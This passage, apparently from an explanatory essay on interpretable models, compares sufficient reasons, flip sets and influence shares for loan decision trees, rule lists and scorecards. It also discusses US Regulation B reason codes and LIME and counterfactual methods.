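For Applicant 1, we first ignore the payment record. Applicants with a clean record, high card use and a short history are refused, as are all applicants with a missed payment and high card use, so we drop the payment record. If we also ignore card use, applicants with a clean record and low card use are approved, so we restore it. If we ignore the history instead, applicants with a clean record and a long history are approved, so we keep the history too, which leaves high card use and a short history.

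The work grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of inputs, so a computer can do it quickly. (Finding the sufficient reason with the *fewest* inputs is much harder, even for trees.) Five of the seven paths in the loan tree contain a condition we could drop in this way. The longest refusal path has four conditions: a missed payment, low card use, a long history and no steady job. The missed payment and the lack of a steady job are enough for the tree to refuse the loan.

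For numerical inputs, Izza and colleagues report the range from the tree's path instead of the exact value. For example, a tree that predicts reoffending may only have checked whether a 20-year-old was 25 or younger. They would then report "aged 25 or under", because "aged 20" is true but needlessly narrow.

A better tree won't always remove the redundant conditions. Imagine an alarm that sounds if at least one of $m$ sensors detects smoke. Any tree that gets this alarm right has to check the sensors one at a time until one detects smoke or none are left. The longest path to an alarm therefore has $m$ conditions, because the first $m-1$ sensors detect nothing and the last one detects smoke. But smoke at the last sensor is a sufficient reason by itself, so the path is $m$ times as long as the reason, and $m$ can be as large as we like. Izza and colleagues prove this, and also argue that only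 a very restricted class of trees has no redundant conditions.

The proof concerns the worst path, which cases may rarely follow. If each sensor independently had an even chance of detecting smoke, half of all cases would stop at the first sensor, with nothing redundant. Izza and colleagues studied how much redundancy occurs in practice, using 67 public datasets and two tree-learning programs, IAI and ITI. IAI is meant to produce interpretable trees, and its trees were limited to six questions per path.

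| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of paths with a redundant condition | 32.1% | 46.9% |
| Average share of possible inputs that follow such a path | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Average time to remove the redundancy from a tree | 0.06 s | 0.29 s |

Redundancy varies widely around the averages. In IAI's tree for a dataset on cars, 86 percent of the 22 paths had redundant conditions, while none of the 61 paths in its tree for handwritten digits did.

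Deep trees produced the most striking examples. On a thyroid dataset, ITI learned a tree with a path of 40 conditions, for which sufficient reasons contained only five or six inputs. Part of this difference is probably due to counting, because ITI often tests the same input several times along a path, and the path length seems to count every test, while the sufficient reason counts each input once. Even so, a doctor reading the path would have to work out which of the 40 conditions mattered.

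Methods that search for the smallest accurate tree don't remove the problem either. One such method produced a tree with eight paths for classifying final tic-tac-toe positions. Six of the paths contain redundant conditions, and one tests five squares when two would determine the classification.

### When the rule says too little

The conditions in a rule list's rule may not be enough to guarantee the verdict, whereas those on a tree path always are, even if some are unnecessary. Applicant 3 has a clean record, high card use, a long credit history and no steady job. The clerk finds that rules 1 to 3 of the loan list don't apply and approves the loan under rule 4, whose only condition is a long history. But a long history does not guarantee approval, because rule 4, like rule 3, is reliable only once rule 2 has been ruled out. The sufficient reason is a clean record and a long history, and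 rule 4 does not include the record. For Applicant 1, the rule that fires is "otherwise, refuse", which gives no reason.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives a less obvious example with six true-or-false inputs:

1. If inputs 1 and 3 are true, answer yes.
2. Otherwise, if inputs 2, 4 and 6 are true, answer no.
3. Otherwise, if input 1 is false and input 3 is true, answer yes.
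4. Otherwise, if inputs 4 and 6 are true, answer no.
5. Otherwise, if inputs 1 and 3 are both false, answer yes.
6. Otherwise, if input 6 is true, answer no.
7. Otherwise, answer yes.

Suppose inputs 2, 4 and 6 are true and the others are false. Rule 2 fires and the answer is no. But inputs 2, 4 and 6 don't guarantee this answer, because if inputs 1 and 3 were also true, rule 1 would fire first and give a yes. Rule 1 can't fire when input 3 is false, and if inputs 4 and 6 are also true, either rule 2 or rule 4 gives a no, whatever the value of input 2. The values of inputs 3, 4 and 6 are therefore a sufficient reason for the answer, although input 3 does not appear in the rule that fired.

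Marques-Silva then calls input 2 irrelevant, which is wrong for the list as printed. We can also stop rule 1 by adding the fact that input 1 is false. We then need input 2, because without it, rule 3 could give a yes. So inputs 1, 2, 4 and 6 are a second sufficient reason, and changing inputs 2 and 3 together would reverse the answer. This mistake gives some support to his general point, because ordinary readers are unlikely to do better than a specialist who overlooked a reason in a list of seven lines.

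### How hard is it to find the reasons?

For trees, the step-by-step procedure always runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, prove that no polynomial-time procedure exists for all rule lists unless P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that a large family of difficult problems can all be solved in polynomial time.

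Rule lists are hard to explain for much the same reason that it is hard to tell whether a given list ever approves anyone. A logic puzzle with many requirements of the form "at least one of these statements must be true" can be turned into a rule list. Each requirement becomes a rule that refuses anyone for whom all of the requirement's statements are false, and the list ends with "otherwise, approve". The list approves someone only if the puzzle has a solution, and no one knows a fast way to solve all such puzzles. In a tree, one only has to look for a leaf marked "approve". Confirming a sufficient reason for a rule list is a similar puzzle, because one has to show that no combination of the remaining inputs would change the verdict. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva show that rule sets are hard to explain too, even if their rules never disagree.

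These results describe the worst case. To test what happens in practice, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva learned 360 rule lists from 72 datasets, each with 6 to 2,055 rules. On a laptop, a logic solver found every sufficient reason and every flip set for every case in the data in under half an hour per list. Most cases had only one sufficient reason but several flip sets. The flip sets were shorter, averaging at most 2.8 inputs for any one case, while the sufficient reasons for some cases averaged almost 16.

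So finding the reasons is hard for a person reading a long list, but much easier for a computer. In *No Silver Bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) therefore argue that readable models need computed explanations, because people who inspect them by hand will often get the reasons wrong or include too much. They also argue that such models are still worth using, because a computer can find their exact reasons efficiently.

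The evidence is weaker for very short lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva left out CORELS and similar algorithms, partly because these produced lists with only a couple of rules. But Rudin recommends short lists. In her three-rule list for predicting arrests, all three rules predict an arrest, so meeting the conditions of any one rule guarantees that prediction, whatever rules come before it. A prediction of "no arrest" is harder to explain, because it means that none of the rules applied.

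### Rules that disagree

If the rules have no order, a rule can sometimes stand on its own, and *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) works out when. Two rules have a *conflicting overlap* if they give different decisions and some possible case satisfies both. If a rule fires and has no conflicting overlap with any other rule, its conditions guarantee the decision. If, in addition, deleting any one of its conditions would change some decision, the rule is itself a sufficient reason, and a person can read it directly.

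The loan rule set meets both requirements. All three rules lead to approval, so they can't conflict, and none has a redundant condition. For Applicant 2, all three fire, and they are exactly the three sufficient reasons in the table.

Suppose the lender adds a fourth rule, "if there is a missed payment, refuse". Someone with a missed payment, low card use, a long history and a steady job then satisfies one rule for approval and one for refusal. If the tie-break is to refuse, meeting the approval rule no longer guarantees approval. To explain any approval under that rule, the lender would also have to mention that the applicant has no missed payments.

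A condition can be redundant for two reasons. The rule's other conditions may already imply it, as when a rule requires both a salary and an age above 10 and only adults have salaries. Or other rules with the same verdict may already cover all the cases that deleting the condition would add. Siala and colleagues searched for this second kind of redundancy, and for conflicting overlaps, in models from four common tools:

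| Tool and type of model | Pairs of opposing rules that overlap | Models with a condition made redundant by other rules |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification trees | none | 175 of 196 |
| IAI, classification trees | none | 135 of 177 |
| Orange, rule sets | about 50% | 13 of 127 |
| Boomer, rule sets | 99% | 20 of 180 |

(The totals include some models that exceeded the one-hour time limit. These account for all 21 of the scikit-learn trees without a redundant condition.)

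Trees and rule sets have nearly opposite weaknesses. Two rules can't both apply to the same case if they require incompatible values of the same input, such as a clean record in one and a missed payment in the other. Every pair of paths in a tree is incompatible in this way, so the paths never conflict. But as a result, many paths include conditions that serve only to separate them from other paths, such as the clean record on Applicant 1's path. Short rules about different inputs have no incompatible conditions, so they often conflict.

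The overlap figures measure how many pairs of rules could both fire, not how often this happens in real cases, so 50 percent for Orange does not mean that half of its decisions involve a conflict. Boomer's figure is 99 percent because it adds up the contributions of many rules that may support different predictions, which Siala and colleagues acknowledge is good for accuracy. Nobody should expect a single Boomer rule to explain a decision, but someone who sees a set of short if-then rules may well assume that any rule that fires is the reason.

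### Is a path with redundant conditions unfaithful?

A defender of decision trees can answer that the path accurately records what happened. The clerk checked Applicant 1's payment record before looking at card use and history. Marques-Silva concedes that redundancy "does not yield incorrect explanations".

This defence relies on the computation test, and it succeeds. The sufficient reason, "high card use and a short history", fails that test. It leaves out a step that the clerk took, and it would be equally correct if the clerk had used the scorecard and added up points. Because it is the same for four different procedures, it can't be a full report of any one of them.

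The critics use a strict form of the guarantee test, which also requires that an explanation contain no superfluous conditions. The path fails this version but passes the ordinary one, because adding a true condition to a set that guarantees the decision doesn't weaken the guarantee. Izza and colleagues want the stricter requirement because people can handle only a few facts at once and unnecessary conditions could distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. These are good reasons to prefer shorter explanations, but they concern usefulness more than faithfulness.

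Marques-Silva also argues that if redundancy were acceptable, one could just as well report every input as the explanation. This reply to the defender isn't convincing, because the loan tree never tests whether Applicant 1 has a steady job. A report that listed the job would be a false record of the computation.

The change test gives the critics a better argument. Someone who reads "refused because of a clean record, high card use and a short history" will probably assume that each of the three made a difference. But the clean record made no difference, since it belongs to no flip set. The path contains no such claim, but readers can easily make this mistake when a letter presents the path as a list of reasons. Giving the sufficient reason avoids the mistake, and the flip sets show that improving either card use or history would be enough to change the decision.

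So a tree path is a faithful explanation if the lender presents it as a record of the steps taken to reach the decision, but not if the lender presents it as a list of what counted against the applicant.

The objection is stronger for rule lists. "Approved because of a long credit history" fails the guarantee test for Applicant 3. It is also an incomplete record, because the clerk had to find that rules 1 to 3 didn't apply. A lender can complete the record by also reporting that those rules didn't apply, which is easy with five rules. With 2,000 rules, a complete record could be too long for anyone to use, and only a computed sufficient reason would be short enough to send to an applicant. The same problem arises in a rule set with conflicts, where a complete record has to include the opposing rules that fired and the tie-break.

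### Models built to have short reasons

One can also choose a model that always has short explanations, instead of shortening them afterwards. Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025), in *Interpretable DNFs*, call a model interpretable if every decision, positive or negative, has a sufficient reason with at most $k$ inputs, for some small number $k$. A decision tree with at most $k$ tests on each path qualifies, even if some of the tests are redundant. Linear models and rule lists may not qualify, because the size of a sufficient reason can grow with the number of inputs in the model.

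A model can have short flip sets for every decision without having short sufficient reasons. Suppose a model answers yes if an even number of its inputs are true. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so any single input is a flip set, but guaranteeing the answer requires knowing every input. However, if every decision has a sufficient reason of at most $k$ inputs, every decision also has a flip set of at most $k$ inputs, unless the model always gives the same answer.

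A DNF ("disjunctive normal form") is a rule set like the one for our loan, in which every rule approves. If no rule has more than $k$ conditions, any rule that fired is a short reason for the approval. To guarantee a refusal, we need enough unmet conditions to block every rule, which could be a long list if there are hundreds of rules.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with nested $k$-DNFs, which arrange conditions in a grid with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. Each rule takes conditions from the rows, always starting from the left, with at most $k$ conditions in total. A rule that contains the third condition in a row must therefore also contain the first two. If an applicant fails several conditions in the same row, the leftmost one blocks every rule that the others would block, so an explanation needs at most one unmet condition per row. This means that $k$ or fewer unmet conditions are enough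 to guarantee any refusal.

The loan rule set is a nested 3-DNF, as is any set of up to three rules with up to three conditions each. Every loan decision therefore has a sufficient reason with at most three inputs.

If the reasons are short, there also needn't be many of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision of a model with yes-or-no inputs has a reason of at most $k$ inputs, then $2k^k$ sets of inputs are enough to explain all its decisions, however many inputs the model has. For $k = 3$, that is 54 sets, which a lender could check and put into plain language in advance.

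Shallow trees offer the same guarantee but can't express every model that has short reasons. If five people decide a proposal by majority vote, three matching votes are always a sufficient reason for the result. A tree that checks one vote at a time must sometimes check all five, because the first four may be evenly split. Cooper and colleagues found nested DNFs competitive with decision trees in accuracy on various datasets. But the guarantee is only that a short reason exists. When a nested DNF rejects a loan applicant, no rule has fired, so the lender still has to work out which unmet conditions to report.

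## Do the points on a scorecard show which factors decided the case?

A scorecard has no single path or rule that a lender could give as the reason for a refusal, so the natural explanation is the list of points. For Applicant 1, the list fully explains the score of 40, including the 60 missing points: 30 for card use, 20 for history and 10 for the job.

The same list shows what made up the score, but not which factors decided the refusal. The lender only checks whether the total reaches 60 and doesn't lend in proportion to the score, so the points alone don't establish that card use mattered most to the refusal and the job least.

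### The scorecard as a weighted vote

We can treat the loan scorecard as a committee whose four members hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 votes. Each member votes for the loan if the applicant meets that member's condition, and the loan passes with at least 60 votes. The number of votes a member holds can be a poor measure of its power to affect the outcome.

The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point about real committees in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). His best-known case is the county board of Nassau County, New York. In 1964 its six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, and no motion could pass without two of them. The member with 21 votes therefore had no power, and neither did the members with two.

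Banzhaf measured power by counting how often a member is decisive, meaning that a winning combination would lose without that member. The loan scorecard has seven winning combinations:

| Conditions met | Points | Decisive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Record, card use | 70 | record, card use |
| Record, history | 60 | record, history |
| Record, card use, history | 90 | record |
| Record, card use, job | 80 | record, card use |
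| Record, history, job | 70 | record, history |
| Card use, history, job | 60 | card use, history, job |
| All four | 100 | none |

Three winning combinations need every one of their members: record with card use, record with history, and card use with history and job. Across the table, the record is decisive five times, card use and history three times each, and the job once. Dividing these counts by their total of twelve gives influence shares of 5/12 for the record, 3/12 each for card use and history, and 1/12 for the job.

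The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had proposed a different count in 1954. The members join one at a time in a random order, and the credit goes to the member who brings the total up to the cutoff. Of the 24 possible orders, the record gets the credit in 10, card use and history in 6 each, and the job in 2. The shares are again 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. This agreement is a coincidence. For a scorecard with points of 20, 10 and 10 and a cutoff of 30, the largest factor has a share of 3/5 by Banzhaf's count and 2/3 by Shapley and Shubik's. (The SHAP method for dividing up a model's prediction builds on Shapley's work.)

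Card use and history have equal influence on the loan by either count, although one earns 30 points and the other 20. If the lender swapped their points, each of the sixteen kinds of applicant would still get the same decision.

If the lender keeps the points and moves the cutoff, the influence changes. These are Banzhaf's shares, in percent:

| Cutoff | Record | Card use | History | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
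| 60 | 42 | 25 | 25 | 8 |
| 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 80 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A long history matters no more than a steady job when the cutoff is 70, and all four conditions matter equally when the cutoff is 100, because every one of them is required.

Influence shares have two limits as explanations. They count every combination once, however rare it is among real applicants. If everyone who applied had a clean record, for example, the job would never matter, because they would need only low card use or a long history to be approved. The shares also describe the lender's policy as a whole, so Applicant 1 can't tell from the job's share of 1/12 whether the job mattered in this refusal.

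### What decided a single case

Sufficient reasons show which factors decided the case, and on a scorecard they can be found with simple arithmetic. For Applicant 2, who meets all four conditions, they are the three smallest combinations of those conditions that guarantee the decision.

Unmet conditions are a sufficient reason for refusal only if the applicant couldn't reach 60 points even by meeting all the others. On our scorecard, they must therefore be worth more than 40 points. Card use and history, the only sufficient reason for Applicant 1's refusal, are worth 50 together. Either one paired with the job is worth at most 40.

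Applicant 1 lost ten points for having no steady job, but this did not affect the refusal. An explanation of the score can faithfully cite the missing job, but an explanation of the refusal cannot, even as a partial reason.

Finding a *smallest* sufficient reason can be very hard for trees, but it is easy for scorecards and other linear models. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, describe a greedy method that they adapted from earlier work. Let $w_j x_j$ be what input $j$ contributes to the applicant's score, and let $\alpha_j$ be the least it could contribute for any applicant. If we know nothing about the applicant, the lowest possible score is $b + \sum_j \alpha_j$, where $b$ is a constant. Learning the value of input $j$ raises this guaranteed minimum by

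$$\delta_j = w_j x_j - \alpha_j .$$

To explain an approval, we add inputs to the explanation in decreasing order of $\delta_j$ until the guaranteed minimum reaches the cutoff. For Applicant 2, the minimum starts at 0. The payment record raises it to 40 and card use raises it to 70, so these two inputs are a smallest sufficient reason.

We explain a refusal the same way, except that we start from the highest possible score and lower it. For Applicant 1, the maximum starts at 100. High card use lowers it to 70, and a short history lowers it to 50. The clean record isn't part of the explanation, because knowing about it doesn't lower the maximum.

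No smaller set would be enough. If the method stops after $k$ inputs, then the $k-1$ inputs with the largest effects were not enough, and no other $k-1$ inputs have a larger total effect. Most of the computation is sorting, which is fast even for thousands of inputs. However, the method returns only one smallest reason. For Applicant 2, it finds record with card use but leaves out record with history, which is equally short.

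With numerical inputs, the answer also depends on the range of values considered possible. Fernandes and Rocha scaled every input to between 0 and 1 and treated that as its full range. If a lender allows for incomes of up to ten million instead of one million, income could add more points, so an explanation may have to include income to rule out an approval. Scorecards that cap the points for each factor largely avoid this problem.

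### Explaining the strength of a decision and a referral

A sufficient reason guarantees the decision but not the score. Applicant 2 has 100 points, while "clean record and long history" guarantees only 60. If the lender offers lower interest rates to applicants with at least 90 points, this reason explains why Applicant 2 got a loan but not why they got the lower rate. We need the record, card use and history together to explain the rate.

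*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) studies the same gap in models that combine many decision trees and output a confidence score. It defines an explanation's minimum confidence as the model's lowest confidence across all possible cases that fit the explanation. For ordinary sufficient reasons, this minimum was often much lower than the model's confidence in the case being explained. Requiring a higher minimum made the explanations only modestly longer.

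Some lenders also have a middle band in which the model doesn't decide. Suppose our lender approves at 60 or more, refuses below 40, and refers everyone in between to a loan officer. Applicant 1 is now referred. A sufficient reason for the referral has to guarantee a total of at least 40 but below 60. High card use and a short history keep the total below 60, but without a clean payment record it could fall below 40. The payment record is therefore part of the only sufficient reason for the referral, although it was irrelevant when the lender refused Applicant 1 outright.

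The main new result of Fernandes and Rocha concerns such referrals. For each input $j$, let $z_j$ be 1 if the explanation includes it and 0 if not, and let $t_-$ and $t_+$ be the ends of the band. They look for the smallest explanation that keeps the score inside the band:

$$\min \sum_j z_j \quad \text{such that} \quad s_{\max}(z) \le t_+ \ \text{ and } \ s_{\min}(z) \ge t_- ,$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores still possible once the chosen inputs are fixed. For yes-or-no inputs this is still easy. A condition that the applicant meets can only raise the minimum, and an unmet one can only lower the maximum, so we can apply the greedy method to each limit separately. A numerical input somewhere in the middle of its range helps with both limits by different amounts, and then no single ranking of the inputs is right. The general problem is NP-hard, which means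 that no fast method is known that works in every case.

A standard solver was fast enough in practice. Fernandes and Rocha tested it on ten datasets with 4 to 784 inputs, and the average time to explain a referral (a case the model declines to decide) ranged from 1.5 to 167 milliseconds. An older exact method, which doesn't guarantee the smallest explanation, took 0.25 to 65 seconds. Referrals can be very common. On a dataset of spam emails, the model declined to decide 68 percent of test cases. Its accuracy was 95 percent on the rest, compared with 62 percent when it had to decide every case.

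### From points to reason codes

Lenders usually send refused applicants reason codes, not a table of points or a sufficient reason. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal or tell applicants how to obtain them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a statement of reasons to "indicate the principal reason(s)". Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

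The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, explains these duties in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of a score may name only factors in the scoring system. It must include every principal one, even if the applicant won't see what a factor such as "age of automobile" has to do with credit. No set number of reasons is required, but the CFPB advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

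These rules resemble the computation test because the reasons a lender gives must relate to what it actually scored. But they require much less than a full report of the calculation. A lender doesn't have to disclose any points or explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The commentary also covers decisions that a scorecard doesn't make alone. If a score falls in a "gray band" and a loan officer refuses the application, the reasons the lender gives must come from both the score and the officer's assessment. If an applicant passes the scorecard but the officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender has to disclose that fact.

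A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders who used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Under the CFPB commentary, listing these factors does not satisfy the lender's duty to give reasons for refusing credit. US law thus treats explaining a credit score and explaining a lender's decision as separate requirements, partly because the lender may also have considered other things.

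### Two baselines and two main reasons

To choose the principal reasons for a refusal, a lender has to rank the factors on its scorecard. Lenders compare the applicant's points for each factor with a baseline, and name the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. Ranking factors by the most points earned would not explain a refusal, which results from low points.

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a baseline, but its commentary describes two acceptable ones. One is the average points for each factor among applicants whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". The other is the average among all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of either one.

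Let $s_j$ be the applicant's points for factor $j$ and $\bar{s}_j$ the baseline average. The shortfall on that factor is $d_j = \bar{s}_j - s_j$, and the shortfalls add up exactly to the gap between the average total $\bar{S}$ and the applicant's total $S$:

$$\sum_j d_j = \bar{S} - S .$$

Suppose our lender has calculated these averages:

| Factor | Applicant 1 | Applicants at or just above the cutoff | All applicants |
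|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 40 | 36 | 30 |
| Low card use | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Long credit history | 0 | 16 | 10 |
| Steady job | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 40 | 67 | 64 |

Compared with applicants at or just above the cutoff, Applicant 1 is 16 points short on history and 9 short on card use, so history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, Applicant 1 is 18 points short on card use and 10 short on history, so card use is the main reason. The commentary allows both answers, even though the applicant, the scorecard and the decision are the same.

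Averages like these could easily occur. Suppose "just above the cutoff" means up to 70 points. Of the applicants in that range, 70 percent have a clean record and a long history but high card use, 20 percent have only a clean record and low card use, and 10 percent have a missed payment but meet the other three conditions. Then 80 percent have a long history and 30 percent have low card use, which gives averages of 16 and 9 points. Low card use is more common among applicants in general, but many who have it also meet other conditions and score too high to be in this comparison.

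The commentary doesn't define "slightly above". Everyone with exactly 60 points has a long history, so if the lender counted only those applicants, the average for history would rise to the full 20. The lender may calculate the averages when it develops the scorecard or while it uses it. If it updates them after the applicants have changed, Applicant 1's main reason can change even if the scorecard stays the same.

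### Can both reasons be faithful?

The best defence of both answers is that a reason is always relative to a comparison. Asking why an applicant scored lower than people who just passed is different from asking why they scored lower than the typical applicant, so the answers can differ. Applicant 1 lost more points on history than on anything else compared with applicants who just passed, and more on card use than on anything else compared with all applicants. Anyone with the scorecard and the averages can check both statements.

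This defence works for statements that include the comparison. But a letter that gives "length of credit history" as the principal reason usually leaves the comparison out, and the commentary doesn't require it. An applicant will then probably conclude that history mattered more than card use in this refusal. That ranking comes entirely from the baseline. Both factors belong to the only sufficient reason, improving either one would have reversed the decision, and they have equal influence on the lender's policy as a whole.

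The points that Applicant 1 lost, 30 for card use and 20 for history, don't rank the factors neutrally, because they too are measured against a baseline, an applicant with full marks. They also explain only the score, and we have seen that the lender could swap these points without changing any decision.

A more serious problem is that an accepted method can pick out a factor that made no difference. Suppose 95 percent of all applicants have a steady job, but only 40 percent have a long history and 20 percent have low card use. Compared with the average applicant, Applicant 1 is 9.5 points short on the job, 8 on history and 6 on card use, so the letter would give employment as the main reason for the refusal. Employment does account for the largest part of the gap between the two scores, but it is wrong as a reason for the refusal, because the job is not part of any sufficient reason.

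Comparing Applicant 1 with people at or just above the cutoff is safer on this scorecard. Everyone with 60 or 70 points who has a steady job also has a long history, and history earns twice as many points, so Applicant 1's shortfall on history is always larger than the shortfall on employment. Employment can therefore never come first for Applicant 1, but it can still appear further down the list. With the averages in the table, a lender that names the three largest shortfalls would include employment under either baseline.

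The kind of explanation that would serve applicants better depends on why lenders must give reasons. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) describes the purposes as preventing discrimination and educating consumers, who can then improve their credit or correct a mistake. For educating consumers, the most useful letter to Applicant 1 would be "We refused you because your card use is high and your credit history is short. Improving either one would have been enough." This letter passes both the guarantee test and the change test, and it doesn't rank the two factors. It also names the two largest shortfalls under both baselines in the table, so it would probably comply with Regulation B. In the example with many steady jobs, the letter's two factors would differ from the top two in the ranking by all applicants, so a lender would have to justify the letter by the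 other baseline.

Messages to consumers about their credit scores cause similar confusion. Chen and colleagues describe a person who is praised for using less than 30 percent of the available credit and told that lower is better, but also warned about a "thin file" because having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. They call the messages seemingly contradictory, since the person can't tell whether to use more credit or less.

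The two messages could both be faithful to one scorecard, with low card use adding points and a small number of accounts subtracting some. The person still doesn't know how large each effect is or how the two interact. Opening another account might help with the thin file and lower the share of available credit in use, but it might lose points elsewhere. Chen and colleagues argue that showing how the variables produce the score would solve the problem. The person could then see how each change affects the score, but a loan approval would still depend on the particular lender's cutoff.

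### US guidance since 2022

The CFPB issued its 2022 circular because some lenders had begun to use algorithms too complex for anyone to tell why an applicant was refused. It concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons whatever technology they use, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It also noted that explanations added to a black box afterwards only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

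In a second circular, 2023-03, the CFPB addressed the checklists of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. It stated that lenders may not rely on a checklist if its reasons do not specifically and accurately describe why they refused the applicant. This matters for scorecards as well as complex models, because a lender that used an unusual factor could otherwise tick the closest standard phrase.

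The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the dozens of documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the agency's clearest statements about algorithmic refusals, but the act and Regulation B still require lenders to give reasons. The regulation contains no exception for complicated models.

In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that changed Regulation B from 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons in refusal letters. The rule eliminates the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral policy that put a protected group at a disadvantage. It also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

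The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued over the changes on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Rouzer writes for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund.

Other federal regulators have turned to the data behind credit decisions. According to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The Federal Reserve's warning concerns factors like the steady-job condition on our scorecard. The reason code "Employment"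 could be accurate and still not reveal such a problem, because it names the factor the lender scored, not the groups that factor tends to exclude.

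## What do methods that vary the inputs reveal about a known rule?

The only way to study a black box from outside is to change its inputs and watch the output, and researchers have developed many methods for doing this. It is hard to tell how well these methods work on a black box, because nobody knows its true reasons. Readable models such as scorecards are good test cases because we do know their reasons. We already have every sufficient reason and flip set for Applicants 1 and 2, so we can compare them with each method's results.

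We assume that we can run the written model on any inputs, which is easier than resubmitting altered applications to a live system. Even then, a method can produce a true result that readers easily misinterpret.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method changes one input, runs the model again, and counts the input as important if the decision changes. This works for Applicant 1. Low card use or a long history would each have led to approval, while changing the payment record or the job makes no difference. Applicant 2 meets all four conditions, and here the method fails:

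| Condition removed | Points left | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 60 | approve |
| Low card use | 70 | approve |
| Long credit history | 80 | approve |
| Steady job | 90 | approve |

No single change alters the decision for Applicant 2, so the method finds that no condition mattered. But removing both conditions in any of the applicant's four flip sets, such as the clean record and the steady job, would lead to a refusal.

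Each row of the table is correct, and Applicant 2 didn't need any particular condition, but the conditions still played a part in the decision. Testing one input at a time finds every flip set with one input but misses all the larger ones. Testing every combination would find those too when there are four inputs, but 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations.

### Counterfactuals

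A counterfactual is a slightly altered version of a case that gets a different output. For Applicant 1, one counterfactual is the same person with a long credit history. If someone has run the counterfactual through the model, it passes the change test automatically.

A counterfactual can still include changes that have no effect on the decision. Applicant 2 is a counterfactual for Applicant 1, with the same payment record but different card use, history and job. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) classifies the changes in a counterfactual by what happens when they are undone. A change is necessary if undoing it alone restores the original decision, and spurious if undoing it never affects the decision. Here the change of job is spurious. The changes in card use and history are in between, because undoing either one alone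 still leaves an approval, but undoing both brings back the refusal. A list of the three changed inputs would not show these differences.

If we remove changes until every remaining one is needed to flip the decision, the changed inputs form a flip set. But a decision can have several flip sets. A search for Applicant 2 might stop after finding "a missed payment and no steady job", which would not show that card use mattered too.

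*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) gives one reason counterfactuals often disagree with methods that score each input. Counterfactuals focus on whether an input was necessary for the output, while scoring methods tend to focus on whether it was sufficient.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, changes many inputs at once and fits a surrogate to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

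1. Break the case into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a review.
2. Create thousands of altered versions by removing random parts.
3. Run the model on each version.
4. Give more weight to versions that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with only a few nonzero weights, and report those weights as the explanation.

Let $f(z)$ be the model's output for an altered version $z$, and $g(z')$ the surrogate's output for the same version described by which parts are present. LIME minimises

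$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big),$$

where $D$ is the distance from the original case $x$, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated surrogates.

For Applicant 2, removing conditions can produce all sixteen kinds of applicant. If we weight them equally and fit a surrogate with a constant and all four inputs, its weights are 0.625 for the record, 0.375 each for card use and history, and 0.125 for the job. These are in the ratio 5:3:3:1, as were the influence shares we found by treating the scorecard as a committee. But if $\sigma$ is very small, almost all the weight falls on the original and the four versions with one condition removed. The lender approves all five, so the surrogate's weights shrink to nearly zero. A LIME explanation can therefore show the payment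 record as mattering most or show nothing as mattering, depending on the value of $\sigma$, which the reader may never see.

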